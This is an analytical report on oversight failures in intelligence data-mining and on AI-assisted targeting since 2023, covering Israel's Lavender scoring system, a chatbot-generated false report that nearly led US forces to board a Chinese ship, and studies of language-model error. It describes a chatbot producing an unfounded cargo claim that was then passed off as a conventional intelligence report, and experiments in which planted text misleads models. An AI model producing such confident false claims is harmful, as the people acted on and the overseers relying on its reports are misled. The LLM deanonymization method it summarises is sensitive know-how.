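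In February 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported in the National Journal article *TIA Lives On* what had become of the Total Information Awareness (TIA) research. Two main components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office at NSA headquarters, according to an account reproduced in Schneier (2006), *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*. The prototype system that was to combine all the programme's tools was renamed Basketball, and Genoa II, software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks, became Topsail. The contracts were worth $19 million and $3.7 million, according to PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*. The money often continued under the same contracts as before, according to Democracy Now!'s summary of Harris's findings, *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*.

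It is unclear whether this broke the law. Congress had also forbidden any successor programme, whichever department paid for it, and a renamed prototype from the same contractor looks very much like a successor. But the exemption covered tools described only in the classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether Basketball and Topsail were among them. Some members of Congress must have known that part of the work would continue, since they had written the exemption. Harris could not establish whether work on Basketball was still under way in 2006, and none of these accounts shows that either project searched Americans' records.

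The move reduced what the public could find out. While DARPA ran the programme, it published its budgets and plans, and university researchers it funded, such as Jensen and colleagues, published their tests, which anyone could criticise. People without access to classified information could not scrutinise Basketball in this way.

### Threats and totals instead of results

Overseers of these programmes rarely asked how many of the connections were right, and the agencies seldom gave them the means to find out.

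Stellar Wind came up for renewal every 30 to 60 days, and each renewal was based on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. CIA analysts wrote the first ones without knowing what they were for. A CIA official then added a paragraph, supplied by the White House, recommending that the president authorise the surveillance. If a draft did not make a compelling case, a CIA lawyer asked the analysts for more information about threats. Staff who later took over the job called the documents the "scary memos". President Bush signed 43 authorisations in this way. The memoranda did not routinely consider whether the programme had helped against the threats described in earlier ones, and the seriousness of a threat does not show that a particular search works.

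When Judge Walton questioned the phone-record programme in 2009, the government said the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports naming 2,549 phone numbers. It cited three preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened as a result, about one for every 850 numbers. Walton thought that merely opening a preliminary investigation was not "particularly significant", and that after nearly three years the government should be able to explain why the programme's value justified keeping so much information about Americans.

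The developers of ADVISE measured success by technical capacity, such as the number of facts the system could process at once. The DHS inspector general also credited one of the pilots with uncovering previously unknown connections between organised crime and terrorism. The pilot's users were pleased with these connections, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the connections were true.

The quality of intelligence reports came up again in 2012, when a Senate subcommittee published a critical report on fusion centres, the offices through which state and local police share intelligence with federal agencies.

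Congress also received regular reports from the Department of Homeland Security on its own data mining. In the July 2007 report, the DHS Privacy Office described each activity's aims, data sources and privacy safeguards, and the evidence that it was effective. Asking for that evidence was an improvement on the threat memoranda. But the department was assessing its own programmes, and it reported in this detail only on activities that met the definition of data mining. A similar distinction had kept ADVISE's pilots out of the Privacy Office's report the year before.

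### How the problems came to light

Most of these failures are on record because someone with official access found them and wrote them down.

| Problem | Began | Came to light | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed legal review of Stellar Wind | October 2001 | August 2003 | Yoo's successor at the Justice Department |
| Unapproved numbers on the alert list | May 2006 | January 2009 | The Justice Department, in a notice to the court |
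| ADVISE pilots without privacy assessments | Late 2004 | After July 2006 | Homeland Security's privacy officials and inspector general |
| Total Information Awareness research under new names | After September 2003 | February 2006 | A journalist |

The problems went undiscovered for about one and a half to three years. Once overseers had the facts, they often acted quickly. Philbin needed about three months to see what was wrong with Yoo's work, and Walton stopped the NSA's searches less than seven weeks after he learned of the alert list. This supports the view that oversight failed mainly because of limits on who was allowed to know about the programmes, and that overseers were competent when they had the information.

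Oversight mostly corrected mistakes in how agencies chose and handled data, rather than false connections. The court's standard governed which numbers an analyst could start from, and a privacy assessment covers which data an agency may use and how it protects them. A search can satisfy both and still connect an innocent person to a terrorist, as happened with shared phones in the FBI's Seattle interviews. Only the FBI's sample of NSA leads and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's study of twelve claimed successes looked at what came of the leads.

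In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democrats, including Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, who had calculated the cost of the NSA's last phone-record programme. That left one member, two short of the quorum the Board needs to open a new review.

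## AI-made target lists and intelligence reports since 2023

Since 2023, armies and security agencies have taken up AI systems that do work analysts used to do, such as deciding who is a member of an armed group or writing the report that commanders act on. Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from journalists, and most of their sources were anonymous. By contrast, members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could read the classified files when they judged the NSA's phone-record searches.

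In November 2026, the British campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which relies on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches. It concludes that intelligence agencies' software can probably map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. It also notes that the British government exempts the agencies from many of its AI rules.

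### How Lavender scored people

In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed a militant in his home only if he was a senior commander. An officer first had to check the evidence against him and find out where he lived and when he was home, which was manageable for a few dozen names. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. That meant tens of thousands of men, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

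Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the Israeli army turned to software for the names of targets. His investigation for +972 and its sister site Local Call is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. By their account, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for them in everyone else, and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

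Abraham takes his examples of such features from a 2021 book by an officer he identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. The first is a link to a suspect, and the other two are behaviours. Lavender therefore seems to have been a pattern-based search that included link analysis, much like the NSA's SKYNET test in Pakistan.

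Features like these are much less useful in a war. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time during the fighting, because they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife. People whose homes are being bombed also change address. A program trained on peacetime data to associate these changes with militants would find far more people making them in November 2023, most of them for reasons unrelated to militancy.

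Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, about one resident in 62. The total varied because officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and that the program then marked police officers and civil defence workers.

### What "90% accurate" covered

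About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the system's lists without examining why it had selected each person.

One wrong name in ten is far better than anything in the American record, where about one NSA lead in 83 led to something significant. Much of the difference comes from how common militants were in Gaza. If there were 40,000 of them, a list of 37,000 names that was 90% right would include 33,300 militants and 3,700 other people, so the program would have wrongly flagged about 0.16% of everyone else. The first random forest in the SKYNET test had a similar rate, 0.18%. If a program with Lavender's error rates searched 300 million people for 1,000 plotters, it would find about 830 of them and flag 490,000 innocent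 people, so about one name in 590 would be right.

The 90% figure is therefore believable, but it measures only the precision of the list, not how many militants the program missed. Sampling error matters only a little, since a sample of 300 with 90% correct would be consistent with a true figure between about 86% and 93%. The threshold for inclusion matters more. If the list had 20,000 names when staff checked it, and officers later lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more, of which only 60% were right, officers would still be quoting 90% when precision over the whole list had fallen to 76%, with 8,800 people on it by mistake.

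It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that the remaining 10% were not in its military wing. Hamas ran the government of Gaza, so a police officer or a clerk was affiliated with it in some sense. A source who worked with the data scientists said they trained Lavender partly on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He thought this made the program more likely to pick out civilians, because it learned to classify people who communicate like civil defence workers as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked those mistakes as correct.

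The checkers may also have relied on the surveillance data that produced the scores. A man carrying a phone that once belonged to a militant would then look like a militant to them as well.

Abraham's sources described several kinds of wrong match. Some were cases of mistaken identity, in which a person had the same name and nickname as a militant or used a device that a militant had owned. Others were closer to innocent contact, and involved militants' relatives, police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants.

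### Twenty seconds

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He listened to check that the person on the phone was a man, because the army assumed that the armed wings had no women. If it was a man, he could approve the bombing, subject to an estimate of how many other people it would kill. He said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval.

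According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Any of these people would pass the check, and the army would then bomb that man at home with his family.

One officer defended the procedure by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same five weeks. That would have been enough time to open the raw intelligence and check whose phone it was, though perhaps not to clear everyone.

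B. gave a better defence. He said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost someone on October 7. Grief and anger surely distort judgement, but the sample measured only the machine's errors, so it could not show whether officers working by hand would have made more.

Whichever was more accurate, a mistake could kill many people. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In 2008 the US National Research Council had advised against even arresting anyone because of a data-mining result alone. By these officers' account, the army in effect allowed junior targets to be killed on the basis of such a result and a voice check.

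### The army's denial

The IDF, Israel's army, told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it weighs the expected harm to civilians separately for every strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

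Part of this is compatible with the officers' account, since a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds checking a voice. The denial that any such program exists is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army first used it in May 2021 and had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads with it. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing an earlier system, but it worked as the officers say Lavender does.

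The army's critics and defenders also agree on more than the headlines suggest. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to UPI (2024), four days after Abraham's report an army spokesman defended using Lavender to gather and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets before operations.

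Coverage of the story in more newspapers adds little to the evidence. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian, so an article that cites both relies on the same six officers. Counting the two as independent sources would be similar to the mistake agencies made about Maher Arar, when they treated one claim as several.

Some separate evidence comes from a London Review of Books writer, who spent months talking to their own sources about the Israeli army's algorithmic kill lists, and from an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025). The investigation found that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after October 7, and it described ways the army's target selection could go wrong. One Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a system had flagged a group of high school students as potential fighters. The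 only evidence attached to their profiles was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", an exam list with at least 1,000 names. He caught the mistake because he opened the file, and he worried that colleagues under 20, working in a hurry, would not.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. It still finds that the evidence suggests the army sought speed more than accuracy.

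Abraham's best-supported claim is that a scoring program exists, because a serving officer described one in public. The 37,000 figure comes from four officers, the voice check from several, and the 20 seconds from B.'s description of his own work. The 90% figure is the weakest, since it comes from an internal check whose results the army has not published. Not all of the sources had a grievance, which makes them more credible. B. and at least one other defended the system while describing conduct that reflects badly on them.

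### Students' posts

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to revoke the visas of foreign students it perceived as Hamas supporters, an effort that became known as "Catch and Revoke". Privacy International says the effort reviewed student visa holders' social media accounts, and that the administration then sought to collect more such data.

Social media posts are easier to review than phone records because an official who doubts a flag can open the post and read it. Lavender's officers had only a score and a voice to judge by. The program can still link an account to the wrong student, but comparing names, photographs and universities would catch many of those errors.

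A correct flag is much harder to define for support than for membership. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer, but whether he supports one is a matter of judgement. A student might share a Hamas video to condemn it, post a picture of a ruined street in Gaza, or appear in a photograph of a march where somebody else was waving a Hamas flag. If the department counts all of these as support, its program will seem very precise, because such posts and photographs are common. If it counts only wanting Hamas to carry out attacks, the same list might be mostly wrong.

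Lavender's figures had the same weakness when officers broadened who they counted as a Hamas operative. In both cases, an error rate is almost meaningless until the agency states its definition and someone outside the agency can apply it to a sample.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot had made a false connection that spring, during the American war with Iran. The article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied on four unnamed sources.

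An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military.

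The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the boarding. One source told CNN the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

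The chatbot was doing link analysis in the broad sense, since it joined records from different sources and inferred a connection between a ship and a weapons programme. It was also working as a language-model analyst, a system built on a large language model that reads sources, infers links and drafts intelligence reports. The subject was a cargo rather than a person, and the analyst was not looking for terrorists, but agencies could use the same kind of system to infer links from a man's phone calls.

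The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers saw a finished report with no indication that its central claim was one chatbot's answer to one question. Canadian police had similarly made Arar look more dangerous when they described him, a possible witness, as an "Islamic Extremist" in a letter to American customs.

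This claim also needed unusually strong evidence. Suppose one cargo in 100,000 contains parts for a nuclear weapon, and a chatbot wrongly reports such parts in one cargo out of 1,000. The chatbot would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real find. The analyst may have had a reason to ask about this ship, which would improve the odds, but few reasons would improve them a hundredfold.

CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying, so nobody outside the government can tell how the chatbot went wrong. It might have misread a technical term, confused two companies with similar names, or invented the link. Ornedo (2026) adds in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one the government had built. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones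 "wearing lipstick".

All published accounts rely on CNN's four sources, and some retellings changed the story. In CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the analyst's report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered the mistake, which would mean the same person made it and caught it.

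Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The AFP news agency also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. Under that policy, the department would give the same answer whether or not the story was true.

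### Who could see the reasons

| System | What a reviewer had to go on | Length or timing of the review | Errors the review could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, by the officers' account | A score and the voice of the person using the phone | About 20 seconds | Women with a militant's phone |
| State Department review of students | The student's own posts, if an official opened them | Unclear | Misread posts and wrong accounts |
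| Chatbot report on the Chinese ship | A finished report, then the material behind it | Shortly before the planned boarding | The misidentified cargo |

More time would not have helped Lavender's officers much if they still had only a score and a voice to judge by. The officer who found the exam list and the officials who stopped the boarding both checked the material behind the system's output. The officer recognized the mistake as soon as he saw the word "finals". The EU's Court of Justice had a similar concern about self-learning programs that screen air passengers.

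The ship's case is more encouraging than Lavender's because the underlying material existed and somebody checked it before anyone was hurt. It is not clear what prompted the check. If an officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might reach someone less careful. A boarding party and a possible clash with China would also attract senior attention that a report naming one unknown man would not. False connections about ordinary people, such as the subscribers the FBI investigated after the NSA's leads, are much less likely to get a second look before someone acts.

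All three accounts also depend on what sources chose to tell reporters. People tend to go to the press about failures, and an AI report that correctly identified a cargo would probably stay secret. The accounts show how such errors happen and what let them through, but nobody could calculate an error rate from them.

### The Pentagon's rules

In January 2026, a few months before the ship incident, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which aims to create an "AI-first" military. According to Schuler, the strategy calls for AI to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. The Jerusalem Post cites a memo under which all three million of the department's military and civilian staff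 would get direct access to leading AI models at every classification level. Hegseth said the department would "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers.

Attitudes had changed quickly. Two years earlier, Fortune (2024) had reported advice within American intelligence to treat generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend". Officials now argue that the United States cannot afford to fall behind China, which might otherwise make battlefield decisions faster. That is a serious reason to use AI for sorting and searching, but a weaker reason to skip the checking, because quickly boarding the wrong ship would have helped nobody.

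The Pentagon has also kept its principles of responsible use, which require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make staff responsible for using appropriate judgement. If CNN's account is right, the ship report shows how little these principles guarantee by themselves. Officials traced the claim to a chatbot only after the report had circulated and aircraft had taken off. Staff were free to use their judgement throughout, and the analyst chose to pass the chatbot's answer on.

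The principles would be more effective if they came with a procedure. CNN's sources said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the output. Such a standard might require every report to state which claims came from an AI system and to attach the sources that system used. It might also require a second person to check the central claim against those sources before the report goes out, which in the case of the ship would have meant reading one manifest.

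Cohen, one of the two CNN reporters, said on air that a source told him the use of AI in targeting was increasing, with "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths. Software had already generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, Air Force Times reports, citing the Washington Post. American forces also struck a school that day. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school.

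This seems to have been an ordinary outdated record, like those that put wrong names on watchlists long before AI. A person working by hand could have copied it too, but the pace made the error harder to catch. Inquiries into the strike covered whether anyone had verified the target, and there was no official explanation when the Air Force Times article was published.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on AI, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession while the military concentrated on counterterrorism for two decades, and that by 2017 it was already hard to recruit anyone for the work.

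## Whether language-model analysts would make fewer false connections

The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo shows that a language-model analyst can make a dangerous mistake, but one case cannot show how often that happens or whether older methods do better. There are good reasons to expect older methods to do worse. The NSA's program had only phone records when it gave the journalist Ahmad Zaidan a high score. A language model could have read his articles. It could also read the messages between Victor, the bombing suspect in the earlier example, and his housemate Daniel, and find that they argued only about the rent.

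Language models also need fewer examples. The NSA had seven courier phones to learn from, but an analyst can describe a courier to a language model in plain English. Checking a lead with a model may cost only a few dollars, so an agency could check thousands of people before sending an investigator to visit anyone. A model can also give its reasons in words, whereas officers who used Lavender said they had a score and a voice on the phone to go by.

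Sceptics answer that a model which misreads a message will probably misread it again when asked to check it. A fluent report can make weak evidence look strong. Easy searches encourage an agency to ask more questions, and each extra question adds another chance of a coincidental match. An enemy who knows that software reads his messages can plant false ones to mislead it.

Most published experiments test these claims on related tasks, such as matching records or judging whether a statement follows from a text. Two projects are closer to an analyst's job. *VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025) describes a language-model tool for sorting documents into piles, mapping the relationships in them and checking the evidence. Six professional intelligence analysts tried it and gave their opinions, which help show whether the tool is useful but not how many of the relationships were real. *What to Make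 Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) compares models' analyses of crime mysteries with those of novice crowd workers, a weak comparison for software that would do a trained analyst's work.

### Matching accounts to people

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from a privacy experiment. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind an online account. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a description of each user and let it search the web. The agent named the right person for 226 users and the wrong person for 25, and abstained on 86, so 90% of its identifications were correct. The cost was $1 to $4 a person.

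In a larger test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An older method that compares structured facts, such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1% of the accounts at 90% precision. A series of language models summarised what each user had written, drew up a shortlist and reasoned about the most likely candidates. This method found 54% of the accounts at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision.

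This is entity resolution from ordinary prose, which the older programs could hardly do. The researchers used off-the-shelf commercial models, which supports the claim that language models need few examples fairly well. But they still needed known matches to decide how confident a model had to be before they accepted its answer.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish a link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They argue that testing on such people inflates the share of people the models find but not the rate of wrong guesses, since a cautious system should abstain when it has little evidence. That is plausible for people who reveal little, but someone who plants false details about himself might lead the system to make confident wrong guesses.

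### Larger files attract wrong records

Matching works less well when the records are short and the names are similar. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, used French records of companies that had won public contracts. The researchers knew from registration numbers which records belonged to the same company, but hid the numbers from the models. They showed a model some verified records of one company, then asked whether a new record belonged to it. The new record came from either that company or another with a similar name.

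Only the number of verified records varied, from one to sixteen. The open model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of the other companies' records when given one verified record and 36.8% when given sixteen. The error rate rose in all six open models, by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. It also rose by 24 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 points in Claude Haiku 5.5, both with extended reasoning switched off.

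The models also accepted far more of the correct records. They became slightly better at telling correct records from incorrect ones, but mostly they became more likely to accept any record. Each new record adds a town or a word in a name that a stranger's record might happen to share. Length alone does not explain the change, because repeating one record sixteen times lowered the error rate in five of the six open models.

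One wrong record also made the model more likely to accept another. When the researchers replaced one of four verified records with a record from the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record from that company 55% of the time, compared with 31% when all four records were correct.

A known suspect already has a large file in an agency's records, so a language model would be more likely to add to that file the phone number or flight of someone with the same name. Each wrong addition would increase the risk of another.

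A stricter cutoff partly solves the problem. When Han and colleagues used labelled data to set one, five of the models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as when they saw only a company's first record, with no detectable loss of precision. The effect also disappeared with Czech and Bulgarian records that included a full address, because one such record was enough to identify a company, much as a birth date helps to tell air passengers apart.

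### Reasoning about rare events

An analyst who understands base rates should doubt a match that identifies someone as a terrorist. Language models have improved at textbook problems of this kind. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ten classic questions on which people tend to form mistaken beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, and its larger successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten rationally. Both models are now old. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran more than 5,000 trials with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found them near human level on a task that required combining a base rate with new evidence. But the models, like people, judged a hypothetical person harshly for reaching the same conclusion, which could matter if an agency used one model to review another's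 reasoning.

Knowing the formula does not supply the base rate, which for terrorists nobody knows.

Language models can be tested in medicine, where doctors know roughly how common each condition is. *MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model working alone with a system in which the model only talks to the patient and a separate program calculates the probabilities. The model working alone did much worse on rare diseases. It declined to answer those cases more often but was still less accurate when it did answer. The separate program's performance barely changed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that models' accuracy falls almost to zero for the rarest diseases, while that of a simpler program that looks up symptoms stays nearly level.

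*MoBayes* explains its results by models' tendency to favour diseases that appear often in medical writing. In a search for terrorists, this bias could either reduce or increase false connections. A model that favours everyday explanations will make fewer false connections but miss more plotters. But people write a great deal about terrorist plots and very little about innocent calls to Peshawar, so a model might instead favour the plot as an explanation. Medical experiments can't settle which tendency is stronger.

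Separating the reading from the arithmetic is still a good idea, because an agency could then see and correct the base rate in use. But the medical program relies on tables of how often each disease causes each symptom. An agency would need to know how often plotters and everyone else show each suspicious sign, and there are too few plotters to work that out.

Lermen and colleagues tested rarity more directly. They divided Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set and asked models to match each earlier set to the same user's later set in a pool. For 5,000 users the pool contained the later set. For another 5,000 it did not, and the right answer for those users was to abstain. They calculated from the results that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the models would find at least 9% of the matches at a precision of 90%.

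That would be a remarkable result, but 5,000 people are too few to establish it. Suppose an agency searches for 100 million people, of whom 10,000 have a match. At 90% precision, the models would find 900 of those matches and make only 100 false ones, or about one for every million people without a match. To get their estimate, the researchers must have seen no false matches above their cutoff among the 5,000. A true rate of 0.06% could produce that result by luck, but it would mean about 60,000 false matches in the agency's search and a precision of 1.5%.

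*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) compares tests by how many times more likely they are to flag a real target than an innocent person. It estimates this ratio at 4.3 for COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In a search for one plotter among 300,000 people, the ratio would have to be about 300,000 for even half the flags to be right. Reading messages as well as call records should raise the ratio a great deal, but nobody has measured by how much.

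### Reasons and confidence

A language model's explanation helps a reviewer only if its reasoning is correct. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam. Of the explanations the models gave, 86% were coherent, but only 58% had correct reasoning. A reviewer who judged an intelligence report by whether it made sense would therefore let many errors through. Asking for an explanation did raise the share of correct answers from 55% to 62%.

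A language model's explanation sometimes contradicts its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined 132 cases in which a model, nearly always a small one, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one. A reviewer who read the steps would catch the error, but a commander who read only the conclusion would not.

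A model's hedging is hard to use as a sign of error. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Only 4% of wrong answers avoided a definite answer. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so hedging may not indicate error at all, and an agency that used several companies' models would have to learn how reliable a sign it was for each one.

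Models' confidence scores for their answers vary just as much. When shown sixteen of the French company records, Qwen2.5-32B gave a probability above 99% to almost a third of the other companies' records, including most of those it wrongly accepted. OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-24B almost never did.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Repeating a question removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. Kelly and colleagues measured both. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, all easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an instruction exactly. They asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a group counted as reliable only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each.

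The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so ordinary work should produce fewer errors. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which would be less of a problem for an analyst that reads messages. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 2.2% of the answers wrong on a single try. The chance that it would get a question wrong four times in a row was 2.1%. It therefore repeated nearly all its errors, so asking again would hardly have helped. Weaker models gained more from a second try because more of their mistakes were random.

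Checking one model's answer with a different company's model may catch fewer errors than expected, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused hardly any trouble. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models made forecasts on 568 questions,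 and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of language models. Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

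| Test | Panel's majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models: does one sentence follow from another? | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, the same task with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, which of two explanations fits a story better? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, fifteen models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers. An agency without an answer key would not know which model to trust.

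Suppose two models check each claim in turn, and each wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of the false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a standard formula that adds a term for correlation, and at a correlation of 0.3 the share rises to 3.7%. The second check then removes 63% of the first model's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

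They then tested 15 open models on claims with known answers. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families hardly helped. When the researchers used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

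These experiments make it less likely that a third or fourth model would clear the last few thousand innocent people, because in the earlier calculation even a small overlap in the tests' mistakes removed nearly all the benefit of the third test.

### More questions, and planted answers

Cheap checks are an advantage. At $1 to $4 each, checking the three million names in the earlier example would cost $3 million to $12 million, compared with $300 million for a $100 review of each file. But an agency will probably spend the savings on checking additional people whom it had less reason to suspect.

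Suppose an agency's staff have time for only 1,000 strong leads a year, and one in 83 is real, the same share of NSA leads that the FBI found significant. A model that misses nobody and wrongly links one innocent person in 1,000 would find 12 real targets and one false one. If the agency then uses the model on a million people, of whom one in 10,000 is a target, it finds 100 targets and makes about 1,000 false connections. The share of flagged people who are real targets falls from 92% to 9%, though the model's error rates haven't changed.

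An agency might reasonably accept this to find 88 more targets, but it would still have made a thousand times as many false connections. A programme can therefore make more false connections overall even if each check is less likely to produce one.

The claim about planted evidence has been tested least directly. In *Wrong and More Confident*, a red herring in an economics problem cut accuracy from 55% to 44%. When Han and colleagues slipped a wrong record into a company's file, it led models to accept more records from the same source. Neither experiment involved an adversary, but both show that a little planted text could be enough to mislead a model. A plotter might fill his messages with dull details to look ordinary, or mention an innocent person so often that investigators waste time on that person. Phone records can be manipulated in similar ways, but faking years of calls is harder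 than writing a paragraph.

### The person who checks

Agencies usually promise that a person will review the software's output, which works best if people catch the mistakes that models make. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 questions that ask for the best explanation of some facts, a task close to an intelligence analyst's work. People were right 85% of the time on questions that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but 49% of the time, about the rate of guessing, on questions that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. Human reviewers may therefore be least reliable when the model is wrong and they are needed to correct it.

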